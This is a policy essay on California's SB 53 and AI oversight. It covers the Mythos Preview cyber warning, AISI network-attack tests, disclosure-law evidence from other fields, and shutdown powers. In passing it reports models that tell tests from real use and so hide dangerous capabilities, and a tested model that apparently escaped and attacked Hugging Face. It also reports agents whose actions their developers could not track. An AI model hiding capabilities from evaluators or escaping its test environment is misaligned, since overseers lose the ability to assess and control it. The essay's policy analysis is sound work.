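Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that AI vendors can't afford to walk away from California's market. This depends on what the state asks for. Let *V* be the profit a company expects from its government contracts, *S* the other business it gains by accepting the government's terms, and *C* the cost of meeting them. On money alone, the company accepts if

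$$V + S > C$$

If a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue earns $5 million of it from the state, the contract is worth 1% of its revenue. Delaying its main product by a month could cost the developer up to about $42 million in sales, so the state could not buy that delay with a $5 million contract. The developer would probably agree to file an extra incident report, which costs very little. The state has even less leverage over the largest developers, which earn far more than $500 million.

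The value of *S* could change this. The Government Contractor (2026) predicts that California's standard terms will broadly affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. Private buyers such as hospitals and banks can copy the terms only after the state publishes them. If they did, a company that refused the terms would lose much more than its state contracts.

The federal government used its purchasing power more harshly shortly before Newsom's order. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. According to The Decoder, this barred government contractors from using Anthropic's technology in US military work. The department could therefore pressure the company's other customers as well as withdraw its own business. Anthropic did not give in, and a federal judge blocked the designation,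 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026).

The department excluded the company to punish it for keeping limits on its models, not in response to a safety warning. Strong purchasing power can therefore weaken safeguards as easily as strengthen them. Newsom responded in N-5-26 by telling the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation. If the officer considers one improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company. A developer facing opposite demands from the state and federal governments may follow whichever pays more.

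### Who received the Mythos warning

Anthropic (2026) announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme to give defenders a head start. The model had already found high-severity flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Because attackers could use the same ability, Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many of them write or maintain software that others depend on, so when they fix a flaw, they protect everyone who installs the update.

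The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, also received early access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

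| Date in 2026 | Who | What they received | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners | Use of the model | Searched their own code and repaired flaws |
| April and May | AISI | Early access for testing | Measured the model's ability to attack networks |
| 7 April | Everyone else | A public warning with few technical details | Whatever general precautions they could take |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Use of the model, on conditions | Joined the search for flaws |
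| 10 August | California's agencies and local governments | A new state cyber defence programme | Began organising AI-based defences |

The last row comes from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), which credits recent disclosures by leading developers but does not name Mythos. It came 125 days after Anthropic's announcement. Newsom told the California Cybersecurity Integration Center to use AI to find weaknesses, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. He also asked agencies to give local governments better access to such tools and ordered every state agency to appoint an AI cybersecurity officer.

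The center is part of Cal OES, so the same office can receive a confidential warning under SB 53 and help defend the systems at risk. This is probably the most promising use of SB 53's reports that California has set up so far, if developers include enough detail for a technician to act on.

### How dangerous the model was

A company that announces a dangerously capable product is also advertising it, so governments had reason to want an outside opinion. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *That Mythos moment* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was well placed to give one because it had used the same tests since 2023. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

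AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones. AISI also simulated a company network that an attacker could take over only by completing 32 steps in a row. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result applies best to organisations with weak defences.

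In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) quotes both figures in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The rise from 3 to 6 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence. Even the April figure was bad news for a poorly defended target, because an attacker who goes unnoticed can try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and at 60% they give a 99% chance.

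Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes why sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. A few weeks without one don't prove much, since attacks can take months to prepare or discover, and defenders were making repairs. But if the sceptics are right that the two models were about equal, Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders less time than the company had hoped, because OpenAI released a similarly capable model within about two months.

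### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search open-source software, which many companies build into their products. By late May the model had flagged an estimated 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. Security specialists had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical.

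The model was therefore right that a flaw existed roughly nine times in ten, but it often overstated the flaw's severity. If the unchecked reports were of similar quality, the 6,202 reports would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Specialists had checked only 28% of the reports in the 45 days since the announcement. Flaws have to be checked before they are repaired, and at that pace checking the remaining reports would take nearly four more months.

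The partners had separately found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Techzine's *Anthropic’s Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

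Repairs elsewhere were much slower. When Anthropic published its technical write-up, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, according to the website Mostly Serious. Anthropic said the bottleneck was human capacity to sort and report flaws, and then to design and distribute repairs. Mozilla has paid staff who know its code and can send updates straight to users, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may receive dozens of reports at once.

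### The adaptation buffer

In 2025 Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She argued that governments could not expect to restrict such capabilities for long and should use the buffer to prepare. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which divided possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it is a defence, and keeping backups so that a hospital can recover quickly is a remedy.

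Project Glasswing was close to what Toner had in mind, except that a company ran it. A buffer of length *B* is long enough only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{share}} + t_{\text{prepare}} \le B$$

where the three times are those needed to notice the capability, to tell the people who must respond, and to finish their preparations. Early warning can shorten the first two. Most of the delay after 7 April was in the third.

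Defenders can start preparing for a dangerous capability only once someone notices it, and noticing is getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Defenders would then start preparing only after attackers had the model.

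Defenders also have to prepare for more capable models. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The first rate would multiply capability by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it is unclear whether that was a lasting change or a single jump.

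### Why partial repair may not be enough

Defenders have one large advantage, which is that a single repair can protect millions of users. But they have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, defenders repair a share *h* of them, and an attacker finds each flaw with probability *a*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one that still works is

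$$1 - \left(1 - a(1-h)\right)^N$$

With 100 flaws and an attacker who finds each one 10% of the time, the results are:

| Share of flaws repaired | Working flaws the attacker finds, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 99% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

Repairing half the flaws hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding a way in. Most of the benefit comes when few flaws remain, so if the buffer ends with repairs half done, the system may be about as easy to enter as before. Partial repair helps more if an attacker needs several flaws in sequence, or if someone is monitoring the network and can stop an intrusion early. AISI's 32-step test, which had no monitoring, shows how long such a sequence can be, so organisations that can't repair everything would do well to invest in detection.

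Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Breunig bases this on AISI's finding that Mythos did better the more computing it could use. His conclusion is a little too pessimistic for shared software, because users can divide the cost of defending it while each attacker has to pay separately. It fits an organisation with its own unusual software much better, since nobody else will pay to examine that software.

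### Organisations outside the briefing circle

After the June expansion, about 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview for defence. JPMorganChase and other major financial institutions had access from the start, but a credit union with four IT staff had to wait for its suppliers to send updates and then install them, which is a separate cause of delay. Water utilities and hospitals often run old equipment that they can't easily take offline.

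Washington made defensive preparation harder for foreign defenders with its June export-control directive, which barred non-citizens from Mythos. On its face, the directive would have cut off many of the people who maintain open-source software. Restrictions aimed at attackers can also deny a capability to defenders, who are easier to identify and more likely to comply.

State and local governments were losing federal cybersecurity support at the same time. Governor Gavin Newsom of California lists several reductions, including the end in late 2025 of federal funding for a centre that had given thousands of local governments free monitoring and threat intelligence for over two decades. Its services are moving to paid plans, which small towns may not be able to afford. President Trump's proposed budget for 2027 would also cut the federal cybersecurity agency by about $707 million, or roughly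 30%. Newsom is a political opponent of Trump and chose these examples to make a point, but the cuts still matter because a town's water utility needs some organisation to pass warnings on to it, and the centre was one of the main ones doing so.

A government could respond to a warning by buying defensive tools for everyone who can't buy their own. This would use government purchasing more effectively than certification does, because the state would be paying for something developers want to sell. California's new programme is a step in this direction.

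Anthropic withheld details of most flaws and promised to release much more once repairs were widely in place, according to its *Project Glasswing*. Attackers can use a published description of an unrepaired flaw to find it. Releasing a repair can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new code and then target people who haven't updated.

Adding members to the group increases the risk of a leak. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Anthropic's security requirements presumably made the true chance per member much lower, but they also exclude organisations with weak security, which need the most help. Even without knowing about a particular flaw, those organisations can respond to a general warning by installing updates faster, disconnecting equipment that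 doesn't need the internet and testing their backups.

### Biological defences

Biological defences take much longer to prepare than software fixes, which a company can sometimes develop and distribute within days. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast and depended on years of earlier research. A warning that a model can help someone design a biological weapon may not identify the pathogen, so governments would have to rely on general measures such as better ventilation, protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening rules could come into force fairly quickly, but improving ventilation in a country's schools and hospitals would take many years.

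Warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. In his September order, Newsom mentioned apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons (State of California). Governments would need to start most of the work of preparing for this danger long before any particular model triggers a warning. A new warning could still lead them to spend more, but it would come too late to help as much as the Mythos warning helped Firefox.

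### Whether a legal duty would have added anything

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed Mythos Preview to the public, and AISI tested the model with the company's cooperation. SB 53 had been in force for more than three months, but it may not have covered Anthropic, which the Institute for Law & AI did not count among the publicly known frontier developers in January. Even if it did, the model's ability to find software flaws was not a reportable incident, and neither a quarterly summary to Cal OES nor a transparency report on release would have reached Mozilla or Microsoft early enough to give them a head start.

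The partners also received much more than a warning, because they could use the model to search their own code, in a project that Epoch AI values at over $100 million. A duty to inform the state would not have given them that access. Legislators could require developers to give defenders access before a general release, but this would force developers to delay the release, which is already a form of authority over the model.

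A reporting duty would have been more useful if a different company had found the capability first. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety and had commercial reasons to publicise a powerful model. A developer short of money or worried about lawsuits might have released the model without telling anyone what it could do. To help in that case, a law would have to do three things, none of which SB 53 does reliably: cover dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, set a deadline before release, and make someone responsible for warning the people who maintain the affected software.

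A duty could also have given governments more say over who got help. Anthropic chose the first 50 organisations, and it reasonably favoured those whose software the most people use. A public authority might have added water utilities, small hospitals or the emergency services, whose failure would be very harmful even though few other organisations depend on their code. With confidential notice in March, Cal OES could have begun the work Newsom ordered in August. But the agency would have had to recognise the importance of the notice without a public announcement, and it had no programme yet for using it.

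## What disclosure laws and advisory bodies have achieved in other fields

By December 2026 SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it makes accidents rarer. Disclosure laws in other fields have longer records. American factories have reported their toxic emissions since 1987, restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed hygiene grades since 1998, and states began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2003. Public bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board and the World Health Organization (WHO) have also spent decades issuing warnings or recommendations that nobody has to follow.

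The measured benefits are mostly modest, and researchers have seriously challenged one of the best-known results. Disclosure seems to have worked best where the people receiving the information could act on it and an agency with real powers was also watching. Very little of the evidence comes from fields where nobody had authority to act.

### Data-breach notices

Data-breach notices are the closest parallel to SB 53's incident reports. When a company loses customers' personal information, it must tell the people affected, who can warn their bank or freeze their credit so that a thief can't open accounts in their name. Legislators also hoped that companies would improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending the notices.

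In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used Federal Trade Commission data for 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws in different years, they could compare changes in states that already had a law with changes in states that didn't. An earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, found a fall of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

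Romanosky and colleagues did not judge the laws by the number of reported breaches, because companies report many breaches only once a law makes them. In a working version of the paper, they warn that this makes breaches seem to increase after a law passes. California will have the same problem if it widens SB 53's definition of an incident. Reports will go up even if developers become more careful, and opponents may cite the rise as evidence that the law has failed.

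In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) estimated the effects of individual provisions of these laws. For each state that adopted a provision, he combined states without it into a weighted average whose identity-theft rate had followed a similar path before adoption. He estimated the provision's effect as the difference between the two rates after adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
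|---|---|
| Companies must tell the people affected | −5.55% |
| Companies must tell a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Companies must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| The law sets a fixed deadline for notices | −9.32% |
| Theft of encrypted data counts if the thief can decrypt it | −11.46% |
| Victims can sue | −3.40% |
| Companies must report even breaches they judge to be low-risk | +4.91% |

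Kesari's result for regulators is encouraging for SB 53, which also sends reports to a state office. But the breach laws require companies to tell victims too, who can then protect themselves. Cal OES keeps the incident reports it receives under SB 53 confidential, so the people at risk may hear nothing. Kesari's estimate therefore doesn't show that telling only a regulator would work. He couldn't identify the exact mechanism, though he thinks it matters that regulators and credit agencies have more expertise and resources than the average consumer.

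His finding on deadlines supports a fixed deadline over a vague duty to report promptly. It doesn't show whether California should shorten its 15-day deadline to 48 hours, because most of the deadlines he studied were 45, 60 or 90 days.

The rise in the last row is harder to explain. Kesari calls it counter-intuitive and finds little evidence for one explanation, that extra notices prompted more victims to complain. Another possibility, which Romanosky and colleagues take from the legal scholar Fred Cate, is that people stop paying attention when they get too many notices. This gives some support to Cal OES's reluctance to hear about every cybersecurity problem at an AI company, although a trained official should be better than a consumer at spotting the notice that matters.

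All these numbers depend on victims reporting the crime, and many don't. Kesari also had only about twenty years of data, so some of his artificial states match the real ones poorly. The later laws may look weaker than they are, because a national company that had already adjusted to California's rules had nothing left to change when another state copied them. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled". A reduction of between 2% and 10% is a fair reading of the evidence, though the estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

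Embarrassment seems to have contributed little. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which a breached company's shares fell by 0.6% on the day of disclosure and soon recovered. They also cite a study in which breached companies' sales grew faster than those of other companies. OpenAI's rising revenue in the months after the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this pattern, though its sales were growing quickly anyway.

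### Toxic emissions

The Toxics Release Inventory is the usual example of disclosure working. Congress created it in 1986, and factories that release more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report the quantity to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes it. The law didn't order any factory to release less, but the EPA has said that releases fell by about 43% in the first eleven years, or roughly 5% a year.

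Investors and journalists used the data. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the day the data were first published. Print journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher reported pollution, and the average company in the inventory lost $4.1 million in stock-market value that day, or about 0.3%. According to Romanosky and colleagues, Konar and Cohen later found that the companies with the largest share-price falls went on to cut their emissions the most.

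However, how far a company's share price falls doesn't reliably predict what the company will do. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* compares several polluting industries and finds that investors rewarded electric utilities for reducing emissions but didn't punish them for increases, while for chemical companies it was the other way round. Residents may also have learned from the inventory. Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory expanded.

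Showing that disclosure caused the 43% fall is much harder. Nobody had kept such records before the inventory, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with, and factories also faced ordinary pollution rules that regulators could enforce. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* treats the causal claim as a common belief that still needed testing, and notes that most existing research was on share prices.

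The factories also measured or estimated their own emissions. When researchers compared the reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors, they found that large reported falls in air emissions did not always match a similar fall in the air. They also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of real measurements, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is close to

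$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent or round numbers tend to miss this pattern. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid followed a pattern of this kind, but the factories' reports did not. Regulators controlled both chemicals tightly, which gave factories a reason to report low numbers.

The inventory still has some value. A broader digit test found no sign of widespread manipulation, and *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead reports became more accurate over time. Errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it did not exist. The alarming data had been on the EPA's website but had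 led to no public outcry or enforcement. If the danger had been real, publishing the data would not have helped the neighbours until a journalist happened to investigate.

Outsiders could catch these problems because the EPA had its own monitors. Readers of an AI developer's risk assessment usually have no independent data to check it against, unless a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute has tested the same model. A misleading risk assessment would therefore probably go undetected for longer than a misleading emissions report.

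### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a local television station in Los Angeles used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. Twenty-eight days after the last report, Los Angeles County's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection grades in the window. The rule took effect the following month, although each city in the county could decide whether to adopt it.

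In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after hygiene grades were introduced. A restaurant's revenue had not responded to its score before the grades, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Inspectors might simply have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which changing a score couldn't affect, and estimated that these fell by 20%.

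This became one of the most influential findings in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since introduced restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates the researchers could identify. Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding, and discovered the problem with it while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, after three years of work on food safety.

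Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before Los Angeles introduced the grades. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, so illness was already falling across Southern California. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

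Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an equally large "effect". When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They still found a decline relative to the rest of California, though not relative to Southern California, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues had looked for such spillovers and found nothing significant, though spillovers remain possible. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation because it accounts for the timing and the large fall in Orange County.

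Ho and colleagues did not re-examine inspection scores or revenue, so those findings still stand. The grades seem to have changed diners' behavior and restaurants' scores, but the benefit to health remains unproven. An AI disclosure law could similarly lead to better safety documents and more careful customers without reducing the number of dangerous incidents.

Simple grades can also mislead if inspectors apply them inconsistently. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, described faults in the design and practice of grading. New York's inspectors, for example, varied so much that the grades were unreliable. Where people see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing customers existing hygiene scores online as they chose where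 to eat reduced their intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%.

### Why the effect on AI would be hard to measure

Ho and colleagues abandoned their assumption about hospital admissions partly because the number of admissions varied too much. Even if grades had reduced admissions by 20%, they would have had difficulty detecting the effect in their trial. AI incidents are much rarer than food poisoning, so an effect on them would be even harder to detect.

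Suppose an office counts *N* incidents in the year before a new rule, and the rule reduces them by a share *r*. If the incidents are independent of one another, the fall will usually look like chance unless

$$rN > 1.96\sqrt{N(2-r)}$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual 95% standard of statistical confidence. To detect a 6% fall, about the size that Romanosky and colleagues found for breach laws, the office would need at least 2,100 incidents a year. OpenAI has told investigators about just over 80. If all of those had happened in one year, a rule would have to prevent about 29% of them before the change stood out. This also assumes that companies report equally well in both years, which a stricter law is supposed to change.

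Incident counts are therefore unlikely to settle the argument about SB 53 soon. Investigators could learn more by recording who received each warning, what the recipient did and how long it took.

### Investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American aviation accidents and the most serious accidents on railways, roads and waterways. It can demand evidence, but it can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a safety rule. It makes recommendations, and by its own long-run count, recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five of them.

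Federal law makes it awkward for the Secretary of Transportation to ignore the board's recommendations. After receiving one, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing, say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. Airlines, manufacturers and state governments have no equivalent duty, though the board asks them to reply and publishes how they respond.

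An acceptance rate of about 80% somewhat overstates the board's influence, because the board decides which responses are acceptable and may avoid proposing things it knows everyone will refuse. The rate also doesn't show how long adoption took. Around 1970, after a fatal crash in Darien, Connecticut, the board began recommending automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress didn't order railways to install them until 2008, nearly four decades later, after another collision killed 25 people in Los Angeles. The railways finished the work in 2020.

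The board can get results much faster when the regulator agrees. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and planes had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times over about three years before the collision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had access to this kind of data and could have changed the helicopter routes at any time. In March the board urged the FAA to close part of one route, and it did so within days.

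Before the crash, the FAA had the information and the authority to act, but it had no one to study the near misses and make a specific demand of it. An office that receives AI incident reports could do that work, since a developer may treat each odd episode as minor and miss the pattern.

But the board's record is weak evidence that warnings work when nobody has the authority to act on them, because an airline that rejects a recommendation knows that the FAA may turn it into an order. Cal OES has no partner that can issue such orders about AI models. The railways are a closer comparison, because for decades nobody with power over them was willing to impose the board's recommendation, and they mostly didn't adopt it voluntarily.

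The board's accident reports also have an unusual protection. Plaintiffs generally can't use them as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can use much of the underlying factual material. California could give AI incident reports similar protection.

### The WHO's warning in January 2020

On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, then its highest formal alarm. It knew of 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. It advised all governments to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts.

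Most governments had the legal power to do this, and the warning came weeks before hospitals in Europe and the United States filled up. Many still waited to see what would happen. The independent panel that reviewed the international response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month.

The WHO could not make governments act or explain why they hadn't. The International Health Regulations required a country to justify restricting international traffic well beyond the WHO's advice, but not to justify failing to prepare its hospitals. Acting early was also expensive and unpopular, while the harm from waiting was not yet visible.

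Some places responded quickly, but this is little evidence that the WHO's emergency declaration worked. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, a month before the declaration, because its own officials had noticed reports of an unusual pneumonia. It had experience of the SARS epidemic and a plan it could put into effect.

The lost month suggests that adding authority to SB 53 might not be enough. The governments that received the WHO's warning had far more power than California has over AI developers, and many of them didn't use it in time. A state with the power to order a shutdown could also hesitate if the evidence was ambiguous and the developer was warning of heavy losses.

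### What these cases have in common

These cases differ too much to yield a formula, but four conditions recur in the more successful ones. Fung and others, cited by Shen and colleagues, compared 18 transparency policies and found that such policies often fail because the information is poor or companies exploit loopholes, and that they need to suit the people who use them. The cases of the accident investigators and the WHO suggest that it also matters who has to respond and who has power.

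| Condition | Where it held | Whether SB 53 meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who receives the information has a useful choice | Breach victims could freeze their credit | Partly: buyers can read published documents, but not incident reports |
| Others can compare the information and check it | The EPA had its own pollution monitors | Mostly not: developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
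| Another body has power over the people being warned | The FAA can order airlines to change | Partly: courts can act, usually after an incident |
| Someone has to reply | The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days | No |

AI developers best met the first condition by doing something SB 53 did not require. Anthropic gave software maintainers early access to Mythos Preview, which they could use to repair flaws. This resembles a breach notice more than a report to Cal OES, because the warning went to people who could protect themselves.

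AI models are difficult to compare because their danger has no obvious standard unit, whereas lead can be measured in kilograms. One developer may call a model dangerous when it solves a certain set of hacking problems, while another uses a different set and a higher threshold. A buyer who reads both frameworks can't tell which model is safer. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests are closer to a common measure, since it has used the same ones on different companies' models for years. But a shared test can become a poor measure if developers train their models to pass it, much as a restaurant might clean only what the inspector looks at.

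Checking companies' disclosures is a more practical problem with a fairly well understood remedy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on the history of consumer products and energy to argue that governments should use companies' expertise but verify their safety claims independently. The emissions reports support this, since factories' numbers for tightly regulated chemicals looked suspicious precisely where honest reporting could hurt them most. An AI developer faces the same temptation to misreport when a bad test result could delay a release. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but California's auditing laws leave them voluntary.

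AI differs most from the other fields on the third condition. Health inspectors could close unsanitary restaurants before letter grades were introduced, and the EPA could limit many of the chemicals in the inventory. Disclosure in those fields added pressure to existing rules. SB 53 relies more on disclosure alone, so its benefits may be smaller than the modest ones found elsewhere. The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI has added some legal pressure, but only on one company and over one set of incidents.

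California could require AI companies to reply to safety recommendations without giving any official control over a model. Suppose Cal OES had received a report about the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May 2026, and had recommended that the company secure its test environment before running more hacking tests. Under a rule like the one for transport, OpenAI would have had to accept or refuse in writing, with reasons. The transport rule's 90-day deadline would have been too long, since the attack came in July, so a rule for AI would need a deadline of days for urgent recommendations.

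The company could still have refused. But a refusal would have shown that its managers had considered the danger, which they would not want to explain to a court later. Legislators would also have learned of the disagreement while they could still act on it. That would require Cal OES to send refusals to the Legislature promptly, with sensitive details removed, instead of leaving them in a confidential file.

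## What a power to restrict or shut down models would add

A duty to answer safety recommendations would still leave the final decision with the developer. Some governments can already go further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market, and in June the US Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days. California's November proposal would let state officials order an emergency shutdown.

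| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | US export order, June 2026 | California's November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A large developer fails to disclose, report or follow its own framework | A breach of the act, or a systemic risk found in an evaluation | A national-security concern about foreign users | Imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Decider | A court, at the Attorney General's request | The European Commission | The Commerce Department | State officials |
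| Standard of proof | The ordinary civil standard | "Serious and substantiated concern" before it seeks measures against a risk | None made public | "Compelling evidence" |
| Available orders | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Corrections, restriction, withdrawal or recall, and large fines | A licence requirement | The least restrictive measure that works, up to a shutdown |
| Court review | Before any penalty | After the decision | After the order, on narrow grounds | After the order takes effect |
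| Record by December 2026 | No known penalties | Information requests | One suspension | None, since it is not law |

### Europe's first months with the power

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can put increasing pressure on a developer, starting with a legally binding request for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission says it could also withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act calls these last measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

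The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that comes to €600 million.

The Commission was still asking questions in late November. It had sent its first requests on 29 August, about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. On 6 November, 116 days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, the Commission sent both companies more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and what the companies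 had changed since.

The companies had reported incidents to the Commission, as the act requires. But Virkkunen said that she still lacked an overall picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. So the Commission has so far had much the same problem as California, even though the Commission's powers are far greater.

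Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described formal investigations as something the Commission could open. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission also uses its other powers, including evaluations and removal from the market.

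It isn't settled whether the act covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The act exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers OpenAI's tests. A Commission official has argued that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the courts agree, the Commission could act after an escape but would have little basis for inspecting the test environment beforehand. An order restricting sales in Europe also wouldn't stop OpenAI from testing the same model in California.

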